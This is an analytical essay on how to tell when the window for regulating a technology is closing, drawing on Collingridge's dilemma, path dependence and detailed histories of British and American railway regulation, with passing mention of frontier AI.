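# How to tell when the window for regulating a technology is closing

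## What it means for a governance window to close

A governance window is the period in which a government can impose binding rules on a technology without unusual political difficulty or expense. While the window is open, a legislature can forbid a design, limit a use or require a licence, and firms can comply without scrapping much of what they have built. After it closes, the government may still be able to impose the same rule, but it has to compensate owners, exempt existing firms or spend years in court. Campaigners and legislators have warned of closing windows for many technologies, most recently for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them). They seldom say what evidence would show that a window is closing.

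The usual signs that a window is closing are that a few firms come to hold most of the market, expensive equipment accumulates, the industry settles its technical standards, and companies lobby in earnest. An observer could check each of these at the time. Railways, broadcasting, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and social media have been regulated for long enough to compare these signs with what happened next. Any such comparison depends on knowing why rules should become harder to make as a technology ages, and the standard account of this dates from 1980.

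### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know about the harm, present or future, and there must be a way to alter the technology to prevent it. These conditions tend to hold at different times. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the central passage: in a technology's early years "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later, when the effects were obvious, change was hard.

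Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that people deciding about a young technology cannot list its possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. Collingridge therefore thought it hopeless to rely on better forecasting, and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. A decision is "corrigible", in Collingridge's term, when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and putting it right costs little. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the signs that a technology will be hard to correct, which Collingridge drew from cases such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Building many small power stations makes it easier to change plans than building a few enormous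 ones, but it forgoes economies of scale, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

The weak point in the advice to pay for corrigibility is that it doesn't say how much to buy. Croy objects that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. He makes the more modest proposal that the alternatives under development should always include some that are easy to correct. Some harms also come from a technology's core capability. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) gives the example of large quantum computers, which could undermine current security protocols however adaptable their design.

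Regulation since 1980 has gone better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation in the United States and other industrial democracies and finds that control often came late but did come. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up. Advocates of control often lost at first, then gained ground as the harm grew too large to dismiss and engineers showed that the remedies were affordable. More was also known early on than Collingridge supposed, because an unfamiliar machine may still emit familiar pollutants. As a technology ages, then, both the case for rules and the resistance to them get stronger, and either may grow faster. Catching up late also counts as success only where the damage is reversible.

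### How entrenchment arises

A technology is entrenched when so much depends on its present form that changing it is costly and people resist the change. Entrenchment usually begins with money already spent. Bernstein (2006), in *When New Technologies Are Still New*, uses the example of a winding road. A straight road would serve drivers better, but houses and shops now line the bends, and the authorities are unlikely to demolish them. Similarly, a factory owner facing a new rule has already paid for the existing plant, so replacing it makes sense only if the improvement is worth more than the full cost of the new one.

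Increasing returns then widen the gap. As Pearson summarises in *Path dependence path creation roles for incumbents*, the economist W. Brian Arthur traced them to four sources: unit costs fall with scale, makers and users learn, confidence grows with wider adoption, and a network becomes more useful with each new member. Arthur's 1989 model of two competing technologies shows how this can tip a market towards one of them. In an example with invented numbers, half of all buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who comes later, and buyers arrive in random order. As long as neither technology leads by more than four buyers, people follow their own tastes. If chance gives B a lead of five, even a buyer who prefers A does better with B (6 + 5 = 11, against 10), and from then on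 everybody chooses B.

At that moment a government could bring the people who prefer A back to it with a subsidy of just over 1 each. Once B leads by 104, the subsidy would have to be just over 100 each. This is a simple example of a governance window closing, and it happens without any lobbying.

Economists use the term "path dependence" when earlier choices limit what people can easily choose now. The historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which was laid out to stop the type bars of early typewriters from clashing. Engineers solved that problem in the nineteenth century, yet typists who had learned QWERTY declined to retrain for the Dvorak layout of 1932.

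A technology's form and uses settle as well. Telephone companies first sold the telephone as a business tool, and private users turned it into a social one. After such a period of experiment, argument over design and purpose dies down, which scholars of technology call closure. Bernstein adds that people then find it hard even to imagine the alternative, and that a law that departs sharply from settled habits is less likely to work. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) paraphrases Collingridge's book as also saying that entrenchment gives the status quo an unfair advantage in the debate itself.

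Governments contribute to entrenchment through vested rights, which are permissions or property already granted that lawmakers or courts protect from later rules. A town that rezones a street will usually let the existing shops stay, because their owners relied on the old permission. Every licence or charter that a government issues while a technology is young can make it harder to change the rules later.

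By this stage some people have strong reasons to defend things as they are. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why they so often prevail. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $20 million each and save ten million people $20 each. The public would gain twice what the firms would lose, but each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will attend a hearing over $20. George Stigler pointed out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, since a rule can keep rivals out. An entrenched industry may therefore ask for a law that weighs more heavily on newcomers. Steering a regulator or a rule toward an industry's own interests is usually called regulatory capture.

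### Why some windows are short

The time a window takes to close varies. Houses went up along the winding road over decades, while commercial tracking on the internet became routine in about ten years. Bernstein asked why tracking took hold so fast. Websites and advertising firms began to collect personal information in the mid-1990s, mainly with cookies (small files that identify a returning browser), and a public controversy broke out around 2000. By 2006, studies that Bernstein surveyed showed more tracking than before, industry self-regulation had failed, and American law had barely restricted the practice.

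Bernstein attributes the speed to three features together. First, the internet had passed critical mass, the point at which a network has enough users to make joining worthwhile and leaving hard, which Bernstein dates to 1990, when it had four million users. Second, its diffusion was decentralised. Any site could add tracking, a site that gave it up alone would be at a disadvantage to competitors, and no central authority could order every site to switch together. Third, the monitoring was concealed. People told pollsters that they strongly opposed it, but they could not see it happening and rarely used the tools that would have protected them. Many sites shut out those who did reject cookies.

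Bernstein argues that where these conditions hold, the window for protecting privacy is narrower, and that for commercial tracking it "may already be partially closed". Bernstein says only that decision-makers should allow for having fewer options later, and does not claim that the conditions are the only ones that matter or that they always call for early legislation. The argument is a hypothesis drawn from the one case it explains. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation ten years after the article appeared, which shows that the window had not fully closed.

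### Political openings are something else

Political scientists use a similar term, "policy window", for something different. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described it as a short period when advocates can push a proposal through because a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood have come together. A disaster or an election may open one. It closes when attention moves on, but another can open later, sometimes on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal.

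Kingdon's policy window depends on political attention, while the governance window depends on how hard the technology is to regulate, so the two may open and close at different times. A technology may be easy to regulate for years while no legislator takes an interest. A scandal may also prompt a burst of lawmaking long after the technology is entrenched, though the resulting statute will probably spare existing firms. Warnings about a last chance to regulate often confuse the two windows. A failed bill is evidence that a policy window has shut, but on its own it is weak evidence of whether next year's bill would be harder to carry out.

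### Whether entrenchment can be undone

Several writers object to describing closure as a natural process. Genus and Stirling criticise the deterministic overtones of the word "control" and emphasise the role of power. They attribute much of the inflexibility of technologies to closed dealings between policymakers and large firms, experts who serve the organisations that commission them, and subsidies and tax allowances for favoured designs. They also note that Collingridge wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology had become established, and accepted that this might occasionally mean reversing deep commitments. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the Collingridge dilemma as a product of human decisions and institutions. Even *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*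 (2018), from the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most technology regulation, rejects hard determinism and observes that new technologies strengthen governments too.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed lock-in on different grounds. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that QWERTY is an efficient layout and that typists were right to pass over Dvorak. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's superiority came from trials linked to August Dvorak, who had patented the layout. They also argued more generally that if a much better technology exists, somebody can profit by organising the switch.

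That is a serious objection to the claim that markets often get stuck with inferior products, but it does less to weaken the idea of a governance window. A coal plant may be the most profitable choice for its owner and still harm the neighbours, and the owner will fight a rule that strands the investment whether or not economists would call the plant locked in. The critics do show that closing is a matter of degree. Legislatures can buy out owners, override objections and rewrite licences if they are willing to pay for it. A sensible way to test for closure is therefore to look at what a rule cost and what it achieved.

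### The signals and the measures of difficulty

The four signals correspond roughly to the stages of entrenchment.

| Signal | What an observer can count | Why it might show the window closing |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Each firm's share of sales, users or capacity | A few large firms can organise easily |
| Infrastructure lock-in | Money sunk in plant, its remaining working life, and the installed base (equipment in use that a new rule or standard would make obsolete) | A new rule would strand more investment |
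| Standard-setting | Who wrote a technical standard, when, and how much equipment follows it | The design has settled and other products depend on it |
| Lobbying | Disclosed spending, registered lobbyists, election money, and what companies request | Organised interests have formed |

Concentration has the most exact measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares of a market. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, their combined share is 30 per cent and the index rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight by design, but the result depends on how the analyst defines the market. For example, a railway may have a monopoly in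 one valley and a tiny share of national freight.

Every signal can also be interpreted another way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the concentration of nuclear danger in a few plants with technically competent operators as a safety advantage, so concentration can make an industry easier to supervise. A common standard gives lawmakers something definite to write into a statute. Heavy lobbying may mean that a strict law is close to passing, regardless of whether lobbying changes policy, which is disputed.

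Four measures of regulatory difficulty apply to every case. *Reach* is whether the rules bind existing firms and equipment or only new ones. *Delay* is the time between a serious proposal and a rule in force. *Price* is what the change costs in compensation or stranded investment. *Survival* is whether the rule holds up in court and in practice. A statute that passes in a year but exempts every existing operator scores well on delay and poorly on reach. The measures also have to stay separate from the signals that the window is closing. An analyst who cites a large installed base both as the warning and as proof that regulation had become hard has not shown that the warning predicts difficulty.

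A signal is useful to a legislator only if it appears early. Its lead time is the interval between its appearance and the point at which regulating became harder, and a lead time shorter than a legislature needs to pass a law is of little use. The signal should also be absent when the window is not closing. A false alarm is a case in which the signal appeared but effective regulation followed anyway. Suppose that windows closed for five technologies out of twenty, and that heavy lobbying came before all five but also appeared in ten of the other fifteen. Only a third of the warnings would be right, hardly better than the one in four expected from picking technologies at random. Histories of regulatory failure leave out those ten cases, which makes the signal look more reliable than it is. Some false alarms, however, may be warnings that worked because legislators saw the signal and acted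 in time, and a tally of cases cannot distinguish them from cases in which the window was never closing.

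## British railways, 1836–1948: rules that reached only future lines

Private companies built Britain's railways, and each needed its own Act of Parliament before it could take land and lay track. The Act set maximum tolls. Most politicians treated it as a contract that later Parliaments ought not to change, because shareholders had invested on its terms. This was a strong form of the doctrine of vested rights. The earliest plan for controlling railway prices tried to get round the doctrine by writing the public's rights into new Acts from the start.

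### Morrison's proposal of 1836

James Morrison, a wealthy draper and member of Parliament, put that plan to the House of Commons in May 1836, eleven years after the first passenger line opened. Bailey (2003) quotes the speech in *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain*. Morrison argued that competition would not hold down charges, because the first company between two towns would take the best route and could cut its charges when a rival threatened to build, then raise them again once the rival gave up. If a second line were built, the country would have paid for two railways to do the work of one. He also expected engines and track to improve so much that costs might fall to a half or a quarter of their 1836 level. If Parliament fixed the tolls permanently, the public would get none of that gain.

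Morrison proposed that every new railway Act include a clause letting Parliament revise the charges periodically, while giving shareholders a fair return for their capital and risk. Parliament already reviewed the turnpike roads every 21 years. Morrison rejected a cap on dividends because companies could pay out profits under other names. He preferred a board of railway commissioners, but did not propose one because the new Poor Law Commissioners were so unpopular.

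Parliament never reached a decision on the bill that followed. Railway schemes already before the Commons that March involved more than £28 million, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In July Sir Robert Peel, the future prime minister, presented a petition against the bill from shareholders in the Birmingham and Derby Railway. According to Hansard, he complained that investors were in suspense and that some were getting rid of their shares. Morrison withdrew the bill. Hansard records that two years later a member who wanted to revive it told the House he could not work out why Morrison had done so. Pressure from shareholders is the most likely explanation, though there is no direct evidence to settle the question. If so, investors who had only just subscribed their money were able to stop the bill before most of the network existed.

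### Gladstone's bill of 1844

Parliament had expected independent carriers to keep prices down by running their own trains on the companies' track. A Commons committee found in 1839 that this could not work, because the carriers had no right to water their engines or use the stations and so could not compete. By 1844 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and Bailey notes that the bills awaiting a decision would have increased that by half.

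William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade (the ministry for commerce), chaired a new committee that year. It proposed that fifteen years after the Act authorising a new line, the state could buy the line or, if profits were high, cut its charges. New lines would also have to run one cheap train each weekday with covered third-class carriages. In its report, the committee called the moment "an opportunity more favourable than any that can be expected hereafter to recur". This is an early and unusually explicit warning that a chance to regulate would not last. Gladstone repeated the warning in the July debate on the bill, telling the House that the companies "would become stronger by delay", according to Hansard. Peel, by now prime minister, warned that another year's delay would strengthen their monopoly.

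Ministers had already conceded a good deal in February, when Peel distinguished between companies asking for powers for the first time and those that had invested "on the faith of Parliament". Peel said that Parliament might regret having granted the existing companies their powers so lightly, but that it had granted them. Opponents of the bill took this as an assurance that existing railways were safe. Henry Labouchere, who had sat on the committee, replied that the House had expressly allowed the committee to consider rules for existing companies. However, the committee excluded existing lines from the power to buy, although one member, Thomas Gisborne, had wanted it to cover every railway in the country.

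The strongest opposition still came from the old companies. Charles Russell, an MP and chairman of the Great Western Railway, told the House that a deputation representing £50 million of capital had asked Peel to put the bill off for a year. A paper against the bill went out on behalf of 29 companies. Directors wrote to shareholders asking them to lobby MPs, and Peel read out a refusal from one shareholder, a grocer in Deptford.

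The companies feared that the state would buy a few new lines and undercut the old ones, and that an existing railway would fall under the Act as soon as it built a branch. Gladstone suspected another motive, because lawyers and parliamentary agents earned large fees from railway bills and opposition had begun only when the committee proposed having officials examine each scheme first. He also pointed out that Great Western shares had risen from 110 in April to 123 at the end of June, which would be surprising if the bill threatened railway property. According to Hansard, another member, Henry Ward, put the rise down to a favourable decision in the House of Lords. In the same debate, John Bright objected to state purchase on principle, since it would give ministers thousands of jobs to hand out in parliamentary boroughs, and added that only four of seventy railways paid 10 per cent.

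The House approved the bill in principle by 186 votes to 98. Russell voted against it, and a member objected that he had a financial interest but withdrew the objection. Gladstone then made concessions. According to Hansard, he dropped twenty clauses on how the state would exercise its powers, lengthened the wait from 15 years to 21, and added words declaring that the bill did not prejudge whether the state should buy railways. If the state bought a branch, the company that owned the main line could require it to buy the main line too.

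In the same month that Parliament exempted existing companies from forced sale, it extended the rule on third-class travel to any of them that had asked for new powers that session or did so later. Gladstone expected this to cover nearly all of them. The House overruled him, by 73 votes to 41, to make the cheap trains run on Sundays wherever other passenger trains did. The cheap trains cost the companies much less than a forced sale would have, and companies that wanted to grow needed new powers from Parliament in return.

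### The price of a railway

Section 2 of the *Railway Regulation Act, 1844*, in the Irish Statute Book, sets the price for state purchase of a line at 25 times the line's average annual profit over the previous three years. If a line made £90,000, £100,000 and £110,000 in those years, its average profit would be £100,000 and its price £2.5 million. The state would then earn 4 per cent a year on its money if profits held steady.

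For a company with £1 million of share capital, those profits are a return of 10 per cent, and the formula pays two and a half times what shareholders put in. With £2 million of capital, the return is only 5 per cent. Any company earning less than 10 per cent could ask an arbitrator to add something for its future prospects, so the formula was only a minimum for weaker companies. Cutting charges instead was also expensive, because the committee's plan obliged the government to guarantee the company a fixed rate of profit while the lower charges applied. Morrison later complained that this promised shareholders an enormous dividend.

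Section 4 of the 1844 Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, also barred the Treasury from giving notice of purchase or of lower charges until Parliament had passed another Act providing the money and settling the procedure. The 1844 Act therefore gave the government very little that a later Parliament could not have granted. Its main use was to warn investors in new lines, so that they could not later call a purchase a breach of faith.

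The purchase option fell due in 1865. By then it covered five-sixths of the railway mileage, according to an article of that year on Dickens Journals Online. The network had grown so much that exempting existing lines mattered less than it had seemed to in 1844. But the remaining sixth included early trunk routes such as London to Birmingham, and buying the branches without them would have made little sense. Profits had also fallen, and because every railway now earned under 10 per cent, every company could demand arbitration.

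Gladstone, by now Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons in February 1865 that the government would bring in no bill that session to act on the 1844 law, as Hansard reports. In private he favoured buying the railways and leasing them out, and complained that the companies "were becoming powers in the state". A royal commission reported in 1867 and found the option to buy unworkable. According to Bailey, its reasons were that parts of many lines dated from before the Act, and that the companies' accounts were incomplete and drawn up on different principles, so nobody could work out the profits on which the price depended. The companies had broken the law by keeping such accounts, but the commission showed no interest in prosecuting them.

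Cost was probably the larger obstacle. William Galt, the best-known advocate of state ownership, told the commission that compulsory purchase of railways worth £400 or £500 million was out of the question. In 1844 the companies' supporters had put the total at no more than £100 million. The price formula also gave odd results for the weakest lines. According to Hansard's *Royal Commission on Railways*, the Earl of Derby asked what 25 years' purchase would come to for a railway that had earned nothing. The power did not lapse, but no government ever used it. A member proposed an inquiry into using it as late as 1888, according to Hansard's *Government Control of Railways*.

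Bailey concludes that Gladstone's scheme might have worked twenty years earlier, before anyone had laid a mile of track, but that by 1844 it was too late. That is plausible for the old lines, but it doesn't explain why the state left alone the five-sixths of the network whose investors had been warned from the start.

### Vote trading in the railway mania

The 1844 Act hardly deterred investors. In the next two sessions Parliament considered 718 railway bills, and many of its members had money in the schemes. To keep private interests out, the Commons sorted competing schemes into groups and sent each group to a committee of five. A member could not sit on a committee if he had invested in one of its lines or if a line would cross his constituency. The full House nearly always accepted the committees' decisions.

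The rule still let two members favour each other's railways. In *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021) tried to measure how often this happened. They identified members' interests from the companies' lists of subscribers and the routes of the proposed lines, then matched these interests with committee membership. A trade was possible when A judged B's line and B judged A's, or when three members formed a similar circle. For example, Viscount Pollington, the member for Pontefract, sat on the committee for a line through Guildford. Ross Mangles, the member for Guildford, had several thousand pounds in that line and sat on the committee for an extension through Pontefract, and both lines passed.

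One such pair does not prove vote trading, so the paper tests for a wider pattern. If members traded votes, a member's success rate (the share of the lines he had an interest in that won approval) should rise with the success rates of his possible partners. It did, after allowing for party, business connections and other differences. The coefficient linking the two averaged 0.825 in 1845 and 0.55 in 1846, where zero means no connection. Multiplying the 1845 coefficient by the average weight of each link (0.27) and the average number of partners (3.7) gives about 0.82. Including favours returned in later rounds raises this to 0.87 extra approvals per trading opportunity. With 42 separate opportunities, the estimate for 1845 is about 36 additional railways, or 34 per cent of those approved. For 1846 it is about 37, or 16 per cent. Over both sessions, trades account for nearly a quarter of approvals.

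Nobody recorded how individual committee members voted, so all of this is inference. Good schemes may instead have succeeded together on their merits. The result held for 1845 when tested using the recommendations of the Board of Trade's engineers, but the engineers made no recommendations in 1846. The inference is also supported by the fact that members had usually acquired their interests well before they knew which committee they would join, and the study found no sign that friends had arranged to judge each other's lines.

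The trades seem to have produced worse railways. Shares in companies that could have benefited sold at a discount of 16 or 31 per cent, depending on how one values partly paid shares. Investors' losses totalled an estimated one-third of one per cent to one per cent of Britain's annual output. Some of that was a transfer to landowners and contractors rather than a loss to the country.

These findings show that private interests influenced how members granted permissions, and so shaped the network while it was still being planned. They don't show that the same members blocked regulation. The Board of Trade's engineers could have limited private influence on the network, but the Commons resented their advice in 1845 and they stopped giving it.

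Scholars disagree about whether officials would have planned a better network. The historian Mark Casson designed an alternative with 13,000 miles of track that would have served Britain in 1914 as well as the 20,000 miles it had, and he blamed much of the waste on the failure to plan in the 1840s. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, accepts the estimate of waste but doubts that a lack of planning caused it. Almost everyone in the 1840s, including Peel, thought that railways should run as straight as possible between large cities. Local traffic turned out to matter more, and by the early 1850s many experts regarded the direct lines as expensive mistakes. A planning office in 1845 would probably have built more direct lines. This is Collingridge's problem of early ignorance, and it is a reason not to assume that a government would have acted well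 if it had acted in time. It is a weaker objection to Morrison's plan, which did not depend on a forecast and only kept open the power to change the charges later.

### The gauge dispute

Most British lines used a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8½ inches, but the Great Western used 7 feet. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, saw the line as a separate system linking London and Bristol. The engineer John Hawkshaw criticised the design in 1838, when changing it would have been fairly cheap, but Odlyzko recounts that the directors and shareholders backed Brunel. Once the two systems met, porters had to move passengers' luggage and all freight between trains.

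A royal commission appointed in 1845 counted roughly 1,900 miles of the narrower gauge and 270 of the broad. Broad-gauge engines did better in its speed trials, but the commissioners recommended the narrower gauge, largely because there was seven times as much of it. The Gauge Act of 1846 required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use the narrower gauge. It did not apply to existing broad-gauge track and allowed exceptions where a railway's own Act specified another gauge, so the Great Western went on extending its system for years. The company voluntarily converted its last broad-gauge line in 1892, as companies in the American South had done with their nonstandard gauge in 1886.

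The track already laid determined which gauge became standard, and it also kept the losing gauge in use for another 46 years. Even so, a settled gauge was easy to write into law, and the 1867 commission listed the common gauge among the successes of railway regulation.

### Amalgamation and the railway interest

Gladstone had noticed before 1844 that fares went up after companies merged. In 1853 another Commons committee advised Parliament to discourage mergers, with little effect. From 1850 to 1875 the London and North Western and the Great Western together absorbed 52 other companies. Even separate companies did not always compete. Galt told the royal commission that the three railways between London and Liverpool all charged the same fares.

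A merger, however, needed an Act, which gave officials a chance to bargain. When two Lancashire companies applied to merge in 1858, the Board of Trade suggested making them build a new station at Wigan and double the track on a branch line. The companies offered to build the station. Their bill failed that year, but they had already begun work on the station when a second bill passed in 1859. As with the third-class trains, companies that came back for new powers could be made to accept new duties.

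The companies were meanwhile organising, and in 1854 their chairmen first met to discuss parliamentary business. A joint committee formed in 1858 soon collapsed, but the companies revived it in June 1867 and later named it the Railway Companies' Association. Members paid a levy of one or two shillings on every £1,000 of revenue. The association followed bills, gave evidence and lobbied both Houses. More companies joined when Parliament debated new controls in 1873.

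Many of the people they needed to persuade were their own directors. The historian Geoffrey Alderman counted the railway directors in the House of Commons, which had around 650 members:

| Period | Railway directors in the Commons |
|---|---|
| 1868–1879 | 106–132 |
| 1880–1891 | 78–108 |
| 1890s | 65–79 |
| 1900s | 34–50 |

At their peak, the railway directors in Parliament, known at the time as "the railway interest", held up to a fifth of the seats, and parties often let members vote as they liked on railway questions. The group was probably less united than its size suggests, since a director of a small Scottish line might want the opposite of what the Great Western wanted.

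### Rules that did reach existing lines

On 12 June 1889 part of a crowded excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind. About 80 people died, many of them children. Government inspectors had recommended the necessary precautions for decades: brakes that come on automatically if a train divides, signals interlocked with the points, and a rule that only one train may occupy a section of track. The inspectors had no power to require these measures. The Regulation of Railways Act, which became law eleven weeks after the accident, let the Board of Trade impose all three on every passenger line, old or new, at the companies' expense.

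The large companies had by then adopted most of these measures, so the law cost them less. The Armagh accident also opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and Parliament might have waited years longer without the accident. Still, Parliament bound existing companies within a single summer, even though scores of their directors sat in the Commons.

Parliament soon moved to control charges as well, where Morrison had failed. The Railway and Canal Traffic Act of 1888 made every company submit a new schedule of maximum freight rates to the Board of Trade. Parliament approved the schedules, which took effect in January 1893, and many companies promptly raised their rates to the new maximum. After traders protested, an Act of 1894 let customers challenge any increase made since the end of 1892 and required the company to justify it. Parliament paid no compensation, although politicians of the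 1840s had thought these contractual terms untouchable. Bailey attributes the change to a weaker belief in the sanctity of property, a wider electorate and a decline in the companies' influence.

The state took over the whole network on 1 January 1948, under the Transport Act of 1947. It paid shareholders about £900 million in government stock. Two world wars had accustomed the country to state control of the railways, and lorries and buses had taken much of their traffic.

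### Dating the signals

Infrastructure lock-in and lobbying appeared first. Shareholders first petitioned against Morrison's bill in 1836, when more than £28 million was at stake in that year's schemes. By 1844 the companies had 2,000 miles of track and could send a deputation to the prime minister. The gauge was largely settled by 1845, and lobbying became permanent in 1867. Concentration is harder to date because a railway could be a local monopoly from the day it opened, but the major wave of mergers came after 1850.

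| Rule | Reach | Delay | Price | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to buy lines or cut charges, 1844 | New lines only | Eight years from Morrison's speech | 25 years' profits or more | Never used |
| Cheap trains, 1844 | New lines, and old companies seeking new powers | Months | Small: one cheap train a day | Held |
| Gauge Act, 1846 | New lines, with exceptions | About a year from the royal commission | Nothing for existing lines | Broad gauge lasted until 1892 |
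| Rate control, 1888–94 | All companies | Six years | No compensation | Held after the 1894 amendment |
| Safety Act, 1889 | All passenger lines | Eleven weeks from Armagh, decades from the first advice | Companies paid | Held |
| Nationalisation, 1948 | Whole network | 104 years from the first power to buy | About £900 million | Lasted until the 1990s |

If control over profits had become hard by 1844, investment and shareholder lobbying gave as much as eight years' warning. That was long enough to pass a law, and Morrison had one drafted. The mergers, the companies' association and the peak in the number of directors in the Commons came too late to serve as warnings. They also wrongly suggested that the window for regulating safety and freight rates had closed. In 1875 the industry was concentrated, its gauge was settled, hundreds of millions of pounds had been sunk in track and more than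 a hundred directors sat in the Commons, yet within twenty years Parliament had regulated the existing companies' safety and freight rates.

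## American railroads, 1870–1910: regulation after consolidation

Congress first regulated railroad rates in 1887, when the United States had about 149,000 miles of railroad. Within ten years the Supreme Court had taken away most of the new regulator's power. When Congress restored that power in 1906, seven groups of owners controlled roughly two-thirds of the network, which had grown by half since 1887. Yet the 1906 law did not fail, exempt existing companies or require huge compensation payments, so concentration and sunk investment do not reliably show that a governance window has closed.

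### State laws in the 1870s

Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin capped railroad charges or set up commissions to do so. These measures became known as the Granger laws, after the Grange, a farmers' association. The railroads objected, much as British companies had, that their charters were contracts. But after the Supreme Court held in 1819 that a charter was a contract, many states had reserved the power to amend the charters they granted. James Morrison had wanted every British railway Act to reserve a similar power.

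In 1877 the Supreme Court held in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about price limits at Chicago's grain warehouses, that a legislature could regulate the prices of private businesses in which the public had an interest. On the same day it upheld several railroad rate laws, relying partly on the states' reserved power to amend corporate charters. By then some legislatures had already begun to loosen their laws. Railroad building had slumped in the depression after 1873, and the companies blamed the rate laws. By 1878 Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa had repealed or greatly weakened theirs.

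Illinois kept its railroad law but lost part of it in court. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, where shippers had more railroads to choose from, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. Illinois law forbade this, but in October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of a journey that crossed its borders, even for the part inside the state. The *Wabash* decision removed state rules when there were no national ones to replace them, unlike preemption, which some now propose for state AI laws and which replaces state law with national law.

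### The Interstate Commerce Act

The House of Representatives had held recorded votes on railroad regulation since 1874, according to Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*. Its main advocate there was John Reagan of Texas, who wanted fixed rules that the courts would enforce. The Senate preferred Shelby Cullom's bill, which set up a commission. In July 1886 the House chose Reagan's version by 134 to 104, with members from the former Confederacy backing it 57 to 4. A compromise between the two bills passed the House the following January by 230 to 48. (These totals include pairs, in which two members on opposite sides agree that neither will vote.)

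The *Wabash* decision came between the two votes, and people often credit it for the law. Poole and Rosenthal conclude from the earlier debates that Congress would have passed some bill without it, and the historian Gabriel Kolko thought the same.

The *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* applied to any railroad carrying passengers or goods between states, whatever its age, whereas Gladstone's purchase option had covered only future lines. The Act required "reasonable and just" rates, made railroads publish them, and banned pools (agreements to share traffic or revenue). It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Section 4 dealt with Gilman's problem by prohibiting a railroad, under similar conditions, from charging more for a short haul than for a longer one that included it, on the same line and in the same direction.

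### Whether the railroads wanted regulation

In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Kolko argued that railroad executives were among the main supporters of federal regulation. Their pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and a federal agency might keep rates steady where private agreements had failed. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, takes a similar view and names William Vanderbilt, head of the New York Central, and his attorney Chauncey Depew as early converts to regulation. Rates on long hauls did rise after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. But the Act also banned pools, which the railroads had wanted the government to enforce, and that is evidence against this view.

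*Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1989) explains the Act as a bargain. The bill had to pass two chambers where different interests were strong, so it gave something to some railroads and to short-haul shippers such as those in Gilman. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987), by the same economists, explains how section 4 could benefit both groups.

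The Wabash prices illustrate the argument. The railroad could comply by cutting Gilman's rate to 15 cents, raising Peoria's to 25, or charging both 20. At 20 cents it would lose 5 cents per hundred pounds from Gilman and gain 5 from Peoria, so it would come out ahead if it carried more freight from Peoria than from Gilman. Ordinarily a competitor would undercut the higher Peoria rate. But a competitor with captive towns of its own would now have to cut rates in those towns too, which makes undercutting expensive. In the model, short-haul rates always fall, and long-haul rates rise unless the railroads were already competing as fiercely as possible.

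Share prices were consistent with this account. Gilligan and colleagues found that the Act helped short-haul shippers, along with railroads that had extensive short-haul traffic and were not heavily regulated by states. They found no evidence that it helped railroads collude.

Poole and Rosenthal tested the 1989 account against the votes in Congress. They placed each representative on a two-dimensional map using his whole voting record, about 900 votes for a typical career, so that members who usually voted alike were close together. They compared how well the map and the economic characteristics of members' states accounted for the railroad votes. On the three closest votes, a guess that every member joined the majority would be right about 55 per cent of the time. The economic variables classified 73 to 81 per cent of members correctly, and the map 91 to 94 per cent. The main division was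 between the South and New England, whereas earlier accounts had stressed the division between short-haul and long-haul shippers in the Midwest. Northern investors increasingly controlled southern railroads, so lower rates would also move money from North to South.

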